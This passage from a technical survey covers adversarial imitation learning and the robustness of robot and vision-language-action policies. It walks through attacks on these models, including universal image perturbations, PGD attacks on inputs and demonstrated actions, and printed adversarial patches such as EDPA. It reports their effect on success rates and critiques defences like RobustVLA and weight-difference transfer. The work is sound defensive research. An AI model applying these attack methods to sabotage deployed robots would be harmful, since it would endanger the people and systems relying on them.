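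In a real task, each best response is an ordinary planning problem. For example, the adversary's reward in each state is the expected loss against the learner's current mixture plus $w\cdot\phi$. Dynamic programming solves this planning problem in time proportional to the number of states, actions and steps. The method always ends at an equilibrium, but in the worst case it may add very many policies first.

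Mixing a few policies also avoids a problem with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which spreads probability over all paths. If a pair of states forms a loop with two possible routes per lap, each extra lap doubles the number of paths. Their probabilities have a finite sum only if the cost of a lap exceeds $\ln 2$, so the learned cost must meet this condition even if the expert never goes near the loop.

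### Results on a grid and with a camera

Chen and colleagues compared their method with maximum margin planning on simulated grids, usually of 9 × 9 cells. They trained on 100 trajectories and measured the distance between learner and expert over 100 more. Their method had the lower loss for every grid size, noise level and amount of data they tried. It also did better when the learner slipped but the expert always moved as intended, and when the learner had to go around obstacles that the expert could cross.

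In a second test, the learner had to pan a camera at a basketball game as a human operator had done, using 46 recorded sequences, half of them for training. Plain regression from the players' positions gave jerky movements, and regression that also used the previous angle drifted away from the operator. The adversarial method followed the operator more smoothly, with significantly lower squared and absolute errors. Maximum margin planning did far worse than all the others. The baselines are old. Neither experiment included an attacker, so the results support the claim that the method can handle unknown experts, but not that it is robust to interference.

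### The worst reward

The adversary can choose the reward instead of choosing the expert. In Syed and Schapire's 2007 apprenticeship game, the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The learner maximises its advantage over the expert under the worst-case weights. In each round, the adversary updates its weights with a no-regret method, and the learner finds the best policy for them by ordinary planning.

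Suppose the features of a drive are progress and distance from other cars, and an expert scores 5 on each. One policy scores 9 and 4, and another scores 3 and 8. Their advantages over the expert are $(4, -1)$ and $(-2, 3)$. If the learner chooses between them with a fair coin, its average advantage is 1 on both features, and therefore 1 for any weights, so it beats the expert on average without knowing the reward.

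This is possible because the weights are known to be nonnegative, so more of any feature never lowers the reward. If the adversary could also pick the negative of every reward, it could penalise any difference from the expert. The learner could then do no better than match the expert, with an advantage of zero.

GAIL, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, replaces the weights with a neural network, the discriminator $D$. As Memarian, Hashemi and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning via Local Lipschitzness*, write it, the game is

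$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi^e}\big[\log(1 - D(s,a))\big] - \lambda\,\mathcal{H}(\pi),$$

where $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy. The discriminator estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner. The learner in turn treats $-\log D$ as its reward, so it earns more for behaviour that looks like the expert's.

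The best discriminator against a fixed learner is $D = \omega^\pi/(\omega^\pi + \omega^e)$, where $\omega^\pi$ and $\omega^e$ are the occupancy measures of the learner and the expert. Suppose the expert spends half its time on each of two state-action pairs, while the learner spends 80% of its time on the first and 20% on the second. Then $D$ is 0.62 on the first pair and 0.29 on the second. The learner's rewards, $-\log D$, are 0.49 and 1.25, which encourage it to choose the second pair more often.

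Apart from the entropy term and a constant, the learner then minimises twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the occupancy measures. A small divergence limits the gap between the learner's and expert's average reward per step for every bounded reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gap is at most the square root of twice the divergence. In the example, the divergence is 0.051, so the limit is 0.32, and the largest gap any such reward can produce is 0.30. In practice, the guarantee depends on the quality of the discriminator, which can miss differences that its network can't represent.

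### Three games over moments

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, put GAIL, behaviour cloning and DAgger into one framework. A moment is the expected value of some function of a policy's behaviour. The adversary picks a cost function $c$ from a class $\mathcal{C}$ that contains the negative of each of its members, and the learner tries to match the expert's moments for all of them. There are three payoffs:

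$$
\begin{aligned}
U_{\text{reward}}(\pi, c) &= \frac1H\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_{h} c(s_h,a_h) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^e}\sum_{h} c(s_h,a_h)\right),\\
U_{\text{off}}(\pi, c) &= \frac1H\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi^e}\sum_{h}\Big[c\big(s_h,\pi(s_h)\big) - c\big(s_h,\pi^e(s_h)\big)\Big],\\
U_{\text{on}}(\pi, c) &= \frac1H\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\sum_{h}\Big[c\big(s_h,\pi(s_h)\big) - c\big(s_h,\pi^e(s_h)\big)\Big].
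\end{aligned}
$$

In the reward game, $c$ is the cost of a single step, and the states come from the learner's and the expert's own runs. In the other two games, $c$ is the total future cost of an action. The off-policy game uses the expert's states and assumes that the learner acts from then on, while the on-policy game uses the learner's states and assumes that the expert takes over. Swamy and colleagues scale $c$ to lie between −1/2 and 1/2.

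| Game | Example | Needs besides demonstrations | Bound on lost return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | GAIL or a close relative | Runs in the environment | $2\epsilon H$ |
| Off-policy | Behaviour cloning | Nothing | $2\epsilon H^2$ |
| On-policy | DAgger | Runs in the environment and an expert on demand | $\epsilon u H$ |

Here $\epsilon$ is the error in solving the game, relative to the largest possible payoff, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. As in the analysis of DAgger, $u$ is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert then takes over.

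### From an approximate equilibrium to a small gap

The bounds come from a short argument, which is easiest to see in the reward game. Suppose training finds a pair $(\hat\pi, \hat c)$ from which neither player can gain more than $\delta/2$ by deviating alone. Then

$$\max_{c} U(\hat\pi, c) - \frac{\delta}{2} \;\le\; U(\hat\pi, \hat c) \;\le\; \min_{\pi} U(\pi, \hat c) + \frac{\delta}{2}.$$

The expert's own policy has a payoff of zero for every cost. If $\Pi$ contains it, the minimum on the right is at most zero, so

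$$\max_{c} U(\hat\pi, c) \;\le\; \delta.$$

Now take any reward $r$ in the class. The adversary could have picked the cost $-r/2$, and for that cost the payoff is the lost return divided by $2H$. Therefore

$$G(\pi^e) - G(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2H\delta.$$

The learner doesn't need to know which reward is the true one, because the bound holds for every reward in the class. With $\delta = 0.01$ and 100 steps, the learner loses at most 2 of a possible 200. If the true reward depends on something outside the class, such as a passenger's comfort, the bound does not apply.

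The choice of game determines how much a fatal mistake raises the payoff during training. Suppose a car earns 1 per step on a road and −1 per step after driving off a cliff. The expert never falls, and the learner drives off at the first of 100 steps with probability 0.1, so its expected loss is 20. In the reward game, the adversary can penalize it for all 100 steps, and the payoff is 0.1. In the off-policy game, the learner differs from the expert in only one of the expert's 100 states, so the payoff is 0.001. Multiplying the reward payoff by $2H$ and the off-policy payoff by $2H^2$ gives the same loss of 20. The on-policy payoff is also 0.001, because the learner and expert behave alike after the fall.

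Errors can still compound under the reward game's linear bound. A learner that errs with probability 0.001 at each step and never recovers loses 4.9 of 100 steps, as in the earlier estimate for behaviour cloning. Its payoff in the reward game is 0.049, and it would have to err about fifty times less often to bring that down to 0.001. Swamy and colleagues likewise note that when recovery is impossible, achieving a fixed error in the game may require a classification error that shrinks as the horizon grows.

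The reward game can also be much harder to solve. In a tree where each of 10 steps offers 4 actions leading to new states, there are 1,048,576 possible paths. A learner that only chooses an action at each of 10 given states has 40 options to compare in all. DAgger and behaviour cloning use this easier search, but their bounds are weaker.

Swamy and colleagues also built an algorithm for each game and tested them on simulated control tasks. Their reward-game method, AdRIL, did better than GAIL in every environment and needed far fewer demonstrations than behaviour cloning on HalfCheetah. Their off-policy method, AdVIL, did about as well as behaviour cloning and an earlier method, ValueDICE, and took about a tenth of ValueDICE's computation.

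A toy drone task shows why the choice of moments matters. The expert dodges each tree by swerving left or right. DAgger averages the two directions and flies into the tree, even with corrections from the expert. The on-policy method, DAeQuIL, uses moments that reward dodging in either direction, and its drone gets through the forest.

### Nature as the adversary

Statisticians use a similar worst case to measure how hard a learning problem is. The engineer commits to a learning algorithm, and nature then picks the hardest problem from a class $\mathcal{P}$. The minimax risk is the best error the engineer can guarantee:

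$$\inf_{\text{algorithm}}\;\sup_{(\pi^e, P)\in\mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{error of the learned policy}\big].$$

Nature chooses once, before the demonstrations, so the data carry some information about the choice. The lower bounds of Simchowitz and colleagues for continuous actions are statements about this game. In their problem class, $n$ demonstrations are enough to reduce the error on the expert's own states to about $\epsilon_n = n^{-s/k}$, where $k$ is the dimension of the function to learn and $s$ measures its smoothness. But for every algorithm that returns a smooth policy, with at most some noise that doesn't depend on the state, nature can choose a problem where the extra cost in use is at least a constant times

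$$\min\left\{1.05^H\,\epsilon_n,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\},$$

where $L$ and $M$ limit how steep and how curved the policy may be. Until the cap applies, 100 more steps multiply this bound by about 130. If $\epsilon_n$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, making up for those steps would take about 17,000 times as many demonstrations.

The bound holds even for an algorithm that knows the cost, so playing against the worst reward can't remove it. The bound depends on the learner not knowing the dynamics, because a learner that knew them could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable. GAIL avoids the bound if it can run its policy in the real environment, but not if it trains only on recorded data.

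Randomising can help in this game. In a one-dimensional example from Simchowitz and colleagues, a deviation $x$ from the right path evolves as $x_{h+1} = \pm\rho x_h + a_h$, and nature picks the sign. Suppose $\rho = 1.1$ and the deviation starts at 0.001. A smooth deterministic policy behaves almost like $a = kx$ near the path, so for one sign the deviation grows by at least 10% per step and reaches 1 within 73 steps.

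Suppose the learner instead tosses a coin at every step to choose between $a = \rho x$ and $a = -\rho x$. One choice removes the deviation for good, and the other multiplies it by 2.2, so the chance that any deviation remains halves at each step. If the damage at a step can't exceed 1, the expected damage at a step never exceeds about 0.002. Tossing the coin once and keeping the same rule for the whole episode would be much worse, because the deviation would keep growing in half of all episodes. The single toss was better in the earlier example of the two junctions, however.

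Simchowitz and colleagues prove that such tricks do not always work. If the system is unstable without control and has enough dimensions, the error grows exponentially with the horizon for every algorithm that only sees demonstrations, even if its policy randomises and has memory. They also show that behaviour cloning avoids this growth when the expert's controller is stable and the demonstrations spread over enough of the state space. The error in use is then at most proportional to the horizon times the error in training, plus a small extra term.

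### Why these games don't cover attacks

The guarantees for an unknown reward and for an attacker come from maximising over different sets:

$$\max_{c\in\mathcal{C}} U(\pi, c) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{f\in F} J(\pi, f).$$

The adversary in the reward game evaluates the learner on undisturbed runs. If no stickers appear in training, a learner that brakes only at stop signs without stickers can therefore have a payoff of zero for every cost function. Chen and colleagues' game has the same gap because its adversary changes what the learner should imitate but not what the learner sees.

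A guarantee against attacks doesn't always cover unknown rewards either. With continuous actions, a learner can stay within a tiny distance of the expert's action under every attack and still go over a cliff, where a reward in $\mathcal{C}$ drops sharply. The best policy against attacks may also differ from the best policy without them. In the two-corridor game with swapped appearances, always turning left minimises the worst-case error, but it is wrong half the time when there is no attack.

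A partial exception arises when doing nothing is one of the allowed attacks. The worst-case error $v$ then also bounds the error on undisturbed runs, so under the 0–1 loss the earlier bound of $2Q_{\max}v$ on the lost return holds for every bounded reward. Solving the reward game gives no comparable guarantee for the attack game.

### GAIL under noise and under attack

Memarian and colleagues trained policies for simulated Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah robots, then added Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the observed state. Ordinary GAIL policies were highly sensitive to the noise.

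Their remedy is to make the discriminator or the policy change slowly with the state, a property called local Lipschitz continuity. For each state-action pair in the training data, projected gradient ascent looks for the small change $\delta$ that alters the discriminator's output most. The discriminator's objective then includes the penalty

$$\beta\cdot\text{average of}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\kappa}\big|D(s+\delta, a) - D(s,a)\big|,$$

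where $\beta$ sets its weight and $\kappa$ the size of the changes. A second version applies the same idea to the policy's action probabilities, much like the smoothing used in reward-based learning.

Both versions withstood the noise better than ordinary GAIL on all three robots. They also beat a version of GAIL trained with random noise, even at its best noise level. Policies that reacted less to small changes generally did better at comparable noise levels.

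The theoretical case for smoothing only the discriminator is weaker. Memarian and colleagues reason that a smooth discriminator gives a smooth reward, which gives a smooth optimal action value and so a smooth policy. They assume that the effect of a small change in the state on later rewards grows by at most a factor $B$ per step. If the reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of state, the slope of the action value in $N$ dimensions is then at most

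$$\sqrt{N}\,L\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(\gamma B)^k.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the sum is 100 for $B = 1$ and 10,000 for $B = 1.01$, and it diverges for $B = 1.02$. A robot that topples after a small push is unlikely to meet this condition. A smooth action value doesn't ensure a smooth policy either. If the value of going right is $s$ and the value of going left is $-s$, both are smooth, but the best action flips at $s = 0$. GAIL's entropy bonus softens such jumps, which may explain why the method worked in practice.

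Smoothness is useful for more than handling noise. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) reports that GAIL trained on stored data performs well only if its learned reward is locally Lipschitz.

Memarian and colleagues' method uses an attack only in training. The noise tests involve no attacker, and they measure smoothness by averaging over random changes instead of finding the worst one.

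In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) did use optimised attacks. They trained three models to predict a car's path over the next 20 steps from 97 numbers describing its motion, its lane and the ten nearest road users. Two of the models, a plain network and a transformer, were trained by behaviour cloning. The third had the same architecture as the plain network but added a GAIL-style discriminator to the cloning loss. The models ran in a real car at three crossings, and a ten-step PGD attack changed each input by up to 0.05. The table gives the error at the end of the predicted path, in metres.

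| Model | Crossing 1 | Crossing 2 | Crossing 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, plain network | 5.30 | 7.99 | 5.88 | 6.39 |
| Cloning, transformer | 6.80 | 5.36 | 6.81 | 6.32 |
| GAIL-style | 5.85 | 7.97 | 5.27 | 6.36 |

Without an attack, every error was below 0.1 metres. Under PGD, the models' average errors were almost the same, and no model was best at all three crossings. Mohan and colleagues write that the plain network suffers most under PGD, but in their results this is true only at crossing 2, where its error was 2 cm larger than the GAIL-style model's. Under the weaker FGSM attack, most errors were about 1.9 metres, but the GAIL-style model's error at crossing 2 was 2.95 metres.

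The discriminator therefore gave no consistent protection. The comparison is quite direct, since the plain network and the GAIL-style model differ only in their training objective. But the predictions never steered the car, so the test doesn't measure compounding errors. The GAIL-style model also trained only on recorded data, whereas GAIL's guarantee depends on running the policy in the environment. Wang and colleagues' tests of ARIL include GAIL policies that do act in their environment as baselines.

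The attack budget may also be a problem, because Mohan and colleagues applied the same limit of 0.05 to every input in its raw units. A 5 cm change in the distance to another car hardly matters. But if lane curvature is measured in inverse metres, a change of 0.05 would turn a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 metres. A good driver would steer differently there, so the robust-expert assumption would fail for this input and some of the measured error may be unavoidable.

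## Min-max training of large robot policies from fixed demonstrations

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large robot policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to actions. Engineers usually start from a network that already handles images and text, then fine-tune it on recorded demonstrations. They rarely have a faithful simulator of the robot's workplace or an expert who can label millions of new states, so they can't run ARIL. They can still attack the recorded examples. For a dataset $D$ of observations $s$ and expert actions $a^e$, the game becomes

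$$\min_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,\,a^e)\sim D}\Big[\max_{f \in F}\; \ell\big(\pi(f(s)),\, a^e\big)\Big].$$

Min-max training from fixed demonstrations uses the formula of Mądry and colleagues with expert actions in place of class labels, so an attack affects the loss on one example but not which states follow. The attacker needs only the learner's gradients, and projected gradient descent (PGD) can approximate the inner maximum without running the robot.

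Doing well in this game gives only a limited guarantee in the original one. If $p$ is the worst-case 0–1 loss under a sensory attack, averaged over the states the expert visits, then the old bound for behaviour cloning, applied to the attacked learner $\pi \circ f$, gives $J(\pi, f) \le H^2 p$. With $p = 0.001$ and $H = 300$ steps, the bound still allows 90 wrong actions.

### One perturbation for every image

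An attacker doesn't need much freedom to defeat a cloned policy. Kalra and colleagues used universal perturbations, which add the same pattern to every camera image. To find the pattern, they sum the gradients of the policy's training loss with respect to the image across the demonstrations, then move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. The pattern may change each pixel by at most 16/256 of the brightness range. The attacker computes it in advance and calculates nothing while the robot runs.

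They attacked five behaviour-cloning methods on three simulated tasks, which were lifting a cube (Lift), moving a can into a bin (Can) and fitting a square nut over a rod (Square). LSTM-GMM adds memory to plain cloning and can represent several alternative actions. Implicit behaviour cloning (IBC) scores candidate actions and picks the best. A diffusion policy gradually turns random noise into an action, and VQ-BET assembles actions from a learned vocabulary. The table gives success rates in percent, each measured over 150 episodes, without and with the attack.

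| Method | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 97 → 7 | 76 → 0 | 50 → 0 |
| LSTM-GMM | 95 → 0 | 90 → 5 | 51 → 0 |
| IBC | 76 → 69 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Diffusion policy | 100 → 47 | 97 → 0 | 96 → 1 |
| VQ-BET | 100 → 41 | 97 → 1 | 59 → 2 |

Success fell by an average of 65% across the five methods on Lift, and by about 98% on the other two tasks. IBC's success rate fell little on Lift, which Kalra and colleagues attribute to the random sampling in its choice of action. The attack may also be weaker against IBC, because it maximises a training loss that involves randomly drawn alternative actions and is only a surrogate for the error of the action IBC finally picks. IBC almost never succeeded on Can and Square even without an attack, so its robustness can't be judged from those results.

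How well a pattern transfers to a policy with unknown weights depends on the task. On Can, a pattern computed on a diffusion policy reduced plain cloning to 1% success, while random noise within the same limit left it at 72%. On Lift, even an independently trained diffusion policy still succeeded 97% of the time against the same kind of pattern. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives some protection on an easy task like Lift, but much less on a harder one like Can.

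### Attacking the demonstrated action

*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds an attacker to fine-tuning. Its main model is $\pi_0$, a VLA that generates a short sequence of actions by flow matching, which starts from random noise and moves it step by step towards a plausible action.

To train such a model, take a demonstrated action $A^1$ and a random draw $A^0$ from a normal distribution, and pick a point between them:

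$$A^\tau = \tau A^1 + (1-\tau) A^0, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1.$$

The network $v_\theta$ receives this point and the observation $o$, which includes the instruction. It has to predict the difference $u = A^0 - A^1$, and its loss is

$$\big\|v_\theta(A^\tau, o) - u\big\|^2.$$

At run time, the policy produces an action by starting from fresh noise and repeatedly taking a small step against the predicted difference.

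The first attacker in RobustVLA shifts the demonstrated action by $\delta$, with every coordinate of $\delta$ at most 0.03 in size. The point between noise and action then moves by $\tau\delta$, and the correct answer becomes $u - \delta$. The attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \big\|v_\theta(A^\tau + \tau\delta,\, o) - u + \delta\big\|^2$$

with three steps of PGD from a random start.

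For example, suppose the demonstrated action is 0.5, the noise is −0.3, and the network predicts −0.7 instead of the correct −0.8. The loss is 0.01, and following this prediction would lead to the action 0.4. The attacker moves the demonstrated action to 0.53, further from the network's answer. If the network doesn't react to the small change in its input, the loss rises to 0.0169. Under the same assumption, the worst case for an error $e$ in one coordinate is

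$$(|e| + \varepsilon)^2 = e^2 + 2\varepsilon|e| + \varepsilon^2,$$

so the attack amounts to an extra penalty on the absolute error.

Guo and colleagues interpret the attack in three ways: as training on noisy actions, as a form of label smoothing that discourages overconfidence, and as a penalty on outliers that the network fits badly. The formula doesn't support the last interpretation, because the extra penalty grows only linearly with the error. It raises the loss by 69% at an error of 0.1 but only 6% at an error of 1, so it puts relatively more weight on small errors. The attack also changes the network's input, which may have a separate benefit because it encourages similar predictions at nearby points.

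This attacker changes the label of an example and never moves the robot, so it is neither sensory nor physical. Real action noise pushes the robot into states that the demonstrations may not contain. Training on shifted labels can make the policy's output steadier, but it can't train the policy to recover from those states.

### A bandit that picks the perturbation

The second attacker corrupts the inputs, choosing among perturbation types such as image noise, dead pixels, a rotated or shifted image, and a reworded instruction. The demonstrated action stays the same because these perturbations don't change the task or the physical state.

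That amounts to the robust-expert assumption, which is reasonable here with one qualification. If the whole image shifts by up to 15% of its width, a bowl appears where another bowl might really have been, and the learner can tell the two cases apart only because the table and the arm shift too.

Training on every type at every step would be expensive, so Guo and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a player repeatedly picks one of several options and learns only the reward of the option it picked. At training step $n$, their method picks the type $\omega$ that maximises

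$$r_n(\omega) + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{N_n(\omega)}},$$

where $r_n(\omega)$ is the recent increase in loss due to that type, in standardised units, and $N_n(\omega)$ is how often the method has picked it. The second term favours types that it has rarely tried. Suppose that $\alpha = 1$ and $n = 100$. A type with a reward of 0.5 after 50 tries scores 0.80, while one with a reward of 0 after five tries scores 0.96, so the second gets another try.

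The pseudocode contradicts this rule by updating the bandit with the negative of the loss, which would favour the mildest perturbation over the most harmful one. The rule in the text is presumably intended, since it fits the stated purpose. Even with that rule, the usual regret guarantee for this kind of bandit requires each option's rewards to come from a fixed distribution. Here the rewards change as the learner improves, so no guarantee about the value of the game follows.

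The complete objective adds both attacks to the ordinary loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \lambda_{\text{in}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}} + \lambda_{\text{out}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}.$$

Both weights are 1. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}$ is the loss under the chosen input perturbation plus PGD noise of up to 8/255 per pixel, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ is the loss under the attack on the action. Guo and colleagues keep the clean loss to protect ordinary performance, an idea from TRADES, an earlier defence for image classifiers.

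The attackers can't influence the clean loss, so including it in the objective doesn't change their best responses, but it can change the learner's choice. With a single attack of weight 1, the learner prefers a policy with a clean loss of 1 and an attacked loss of 5 (total 6) to one with losses of 3 and 4 (total 7), although the second has the lower worst-case loss.

### Worst-case training and average-case tests

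Guo and colleagues tested RobustVLA on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, although training didn't use a simulator. They applied 17 perturbations and compared RobustVLA with the undefended $\pi_0$ and with BYOVLA, an earlier defence that edits distracting regions out of the camera image while the robot runs. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Perturbations | Undefended $\pi_0$ | BYOVLA | RobustVLA |
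|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 95.2 | 95.5 |
| Actions (5) | 44.5 | 43.6 | 53.3 |
| Images (6) | 62.6 | 66.6 | 90.0 |
| Surroundings (3) | 74.8 | 75.3 | 76.9 |
| Instructions (3) | 80.9 | 81.8 | 88.5 |
| All 17 | 62.6 | 64.0 | 76.6 |

RobustVLA's average gain is 12.6 percentage points over BYOVLA and 14.0 over the undefended model. On OpenVLA, an older VLA that outputs actions as tokens, like words in a sentence, the gains are 10.4 and 13.2 points. RobustVLA is about 50 times faster than BYOVLA at run time because it leaves the model's architecture unchanged.

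The improvement on $\pi_0$ is uneven, with dead pixels and random image noise accounting for nearly half of it. On external pushes, which Guo and colleagues say were absent from training, success rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%. The attack on the demonstrated action helped against action noise, as intended, bringing success there to 52.8% even without the input attacks. But the input attacks contributed more overall. Training with them alone gave an average success of 71.7% over all 17 perturbations, compared with 64.8% for the action attack alone.

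RobustVLA trains against a worst case, but Guo and colleagues define robustness as average performance over 17 perturbations. An opponent who could choose among them would hold the policy to its lowest success rate, which rose from 20.8% to 36.0%. Even that figure isn't the game's worst case, because the perturbations have preset strengths and mostly random details, and nobody optimised them against the finished policy.

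To justify maximising the flow-matching loss, Guo and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the adversarial loss and success under action noise. As the loss fell from 0.0686 to 0.0240, success rose from 44.5% to 53.3%. They don't give the number of data points, but the two success rates match those of the undefended and final models in an experiment with four settings, so the correlation may rest on only four points. With four points, the p-value would be 0.047, which agrees with their report of $p < 0.05$. This is some evidence that the loss is a useful guide to success under action noise within one family of models, but it doesn't show that the attack with the highest loss is the most likely to make a robot fail.

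The results on a real robot are more striking. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned policies for a tabletop arm on 25 demonstrations of each of four tasks, such as putting bread on a plate. They then added a neon light and irrelevant objects, disturbed the motor calibration, corrupted the images, and took instructions from imperfect speech recognition. RobustVLA and $\pi_0$ both always succeeded without these disturbances, but with them RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher.

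RobustVLA's advantage over $\pi_0$ seems largest when demonstrations are scarce. On the first task, increasing the demonstrations from 25 to 100 raised $\pi_0$ from 37.5% to 65.0% and RobustVLA from 92.5% to 95.0%. Each figure appears to come from 40 trials, which is enough to establish a gap of 30 points but not a difference of a few points.

### Teaching the visual encoder to ignore a patch

A real-world attacker can put a printed patch in the camera's view more easily than it can alter every pixel. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, defend against such patches by retraining only the visual encoder, the part of a VLA that turns an image into vectors for the rest of the network. Their attack, EDPA, optimises a square patch covering about 5% of the image to move the encoder's output away from its clean-image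 output and to disturb how the image vectors relate to those of the instruction.

Let $E_0$ be the original encoder, $E$ the new one, and $x \oplus \delta$ an image $x$ with the patch $\delta$ on it. The defence minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\tfrac12\big\|E(x) - E_0(x)\big\|^2 + \tfrac12\big\|E(x\oplus\delta) - E_0(x)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The first term keeps the new encoder's output on clean images close to the original encoder's, and the second trains it to produce that same output when a patch is added. Neither term uses the expert's actions, because the original encoder supplies the target. If the new encoder matched the target perfectly, the rest of the network would act as though the patch weren't there. A perfect match is impossible when the patch hides something the robot needs to see.

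The patch and the encoder train together, with one attack step for each encoder update. Every 1,000 updates, the patch restarts from random pixels so that the encoder doesn't adapt to one pattern. This resembles gradient play between two networks, but it isn't quite a zero-sum game, because the attacker maximises one measure of distance while the encoder minimises another.

The next table gives OpenVLA's success rates, in percent, on LIBERO's four task suites before and after this training. UADA is an earlier patch attack that directly targets the robot's actions.

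| Suite | No patch | EDPA patch | UADA patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 85.9 → 82.1 | 0 → 60.6 | 1.1 → 34.6 |
| Object | 88.0 → 82.7 | 0 → 41.4 | 7.5 → 41.2 |
| Goal | 73.1 → 77.2 | 0 → 26.1 | 1.4 → 8.4 |
| Long | 51.9 → 51.0 | 0 → 8.8 | 0.4 → 2.6 |

Without an attack, the defended model scores only about 1.6 points lower on average. The protection is substantial on the first two suites but weak on Long, where each task has many stages and the patch has more time to cause a failure. UADA damages the defended model more than EDPA does on all four suites, though only marginally on one. The damage from an attack that only disturbs the encoder's output is thus a poor guide to the damage an attack aimed at the actions can do.

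Xu and colleagues don't say whether they made new test patches for the retrained encoder. If the patches were designed for the old encoder, the reported success rates with the defense could be too high.

### Borrowing a defence and attacking it again

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, did test a defence against new patches. They mainly studied whether a defence learned on one group of tasks can be transferred to a robot trained for another. They subtracted the weights of an ordinary visual encoder from those of its adversarially trained version and added the difference to the new policy's encoder. This requires encoders with the same structure and starting weights, but no further adversarial training.

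They tested the defence on OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, using one fixed camera and one on the robot's wrist. With patches on both cameras, the undefended policy succeeded 22.2% of the time on the Goal suite and 10.0% on Long. Adding the defence learned on the Spatial suite raised these figures to 87.2% and 68.6%.

To combine the defences from two suites, Zhang and colleagues average their difference vectors and scale the result up to the mean length of the originals, here by a factor of 1.35. The vectors for Spatial and Object were almost perpendicular, so their average was shorter than either one typically was. For two perpendicular vectors of length 1, the average has length 0.71. Without scaling, the average gave less protection than the Spatial vector alone. Doubling the average, which is the same as adding both vectors in full, reduced success both with and without patches.

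All these results come from patches optimised against the undefended policy. The researchers then optimised new patches against each finished policy, again for 50,000 steps. The table compares success rates in percent under the old and new patches.

| Defence | Goal, old | Goal, new | Long, old | Long, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 22.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| From Spatial | 87.2 | 72.6 | 68.6 | 34.6 |
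| From Spatial and Object, rescaled | 95.4 | 81.2 | 79.4 | 46.6 |
| Adversarial training on the suite itself | 96.2 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 43.8 |

On Goal, most of the protection remained. On Long, the policy with its own adversarial training lost nearly half of its success rate, and the borrowed defences lost 33 to 34 points. The attacker therefore gains a great deal by changing its patch, so the defended policies and the old patches aren't in equilibrium.

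A learner that moves first needs a test like the one with new patches, but this test gives only an upper bound on the success the combined defence can guarantee. On Long, that bound is 46.6% against attackers able to use these patches, and a better attacker might lower it. Zhang and colleagues optimised the patches for the two cameras separately, so optimising them jointly could do more harm. The test also doesn't rule out a better policy, so it establishes neither a Stackelberg nor a Nash equilibrium. Guo and colleagues' evaluation includes no attacker trained against the finished policy, so it doesn't support any equilibrium claim.

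Changing the attack method can matter even more than changing the patch. On the original OpenVLA, the combined defence raised success on Goal from 0% to 59.2% under EDPA patches, but only to 2.0% under AGSD, an attack that disrupts the model's attention. When Zhang and colleagues took the weight difference from another defence, SARF, success under AGSD was 71.8%. The weight difference transfers the source policy's protection, including its gaps.

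They also tested $\pi_0$ on a real robot arm with printed EDPA patches, running 100 trials per task and condition. The average success rate fell from 68.0% without a patch to 20.3% with one. The combined defence raised it to 45.8%, close to the 48.5% achieved with adversarial training on the task itself.

### Damage that outlasts the patch

Removing a patch restores the camera's view, but it doesn't put the robot back where it would have been. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm remains by letting an EDPA patch disturb OpenVLA-OFT for a while, removing it, and checking whether the policy could still finish the task in the steps left.

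Any disturbance could be expected to cause some loss, so the researchers added two kinds of random action noise for comparison. At every decision, the noise changed the robot's actions by the same average amount as the patch did. One kind took a new random direction at each decision, and the other kept the same direction throughout the episode. The table gives the percentage of episodes that still succeeded when the disturbance ended five decisions, or two seconds, after the patch had first clearly affected the actions.

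| Disturbance | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised patch | 36.2 | 39.3 |
| Action noise, fixed direction | 87.0 | 85.4 |
| Action noise, new direction each time | 89.9 | 93.3 |
| Patch of random pixels | 95.7 | 93.3 |
| None | 100 | 100 |

A payoff that counts only the size of the action error at each step can't explain this gap. It would score the optimised patch and the two kinds of action noise about equally, yet the chance of finishing afterwards differs by around 50 percentage points. The patch pushes the robot in a more harmful sequence of directions, even though EDPA doesn't optimise it for its effect on later steps.

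The full imitation error $J$ would capture some of the difference, because it includes errors in the states that follow, but it could still miss the part caused by lost time. In these tests, no object left the workspace, and every failure came from running out of steps. If a robot loses time but then acts exactly as the expert would, it adds nothing more to $J$, even though it may already be too late to finish.

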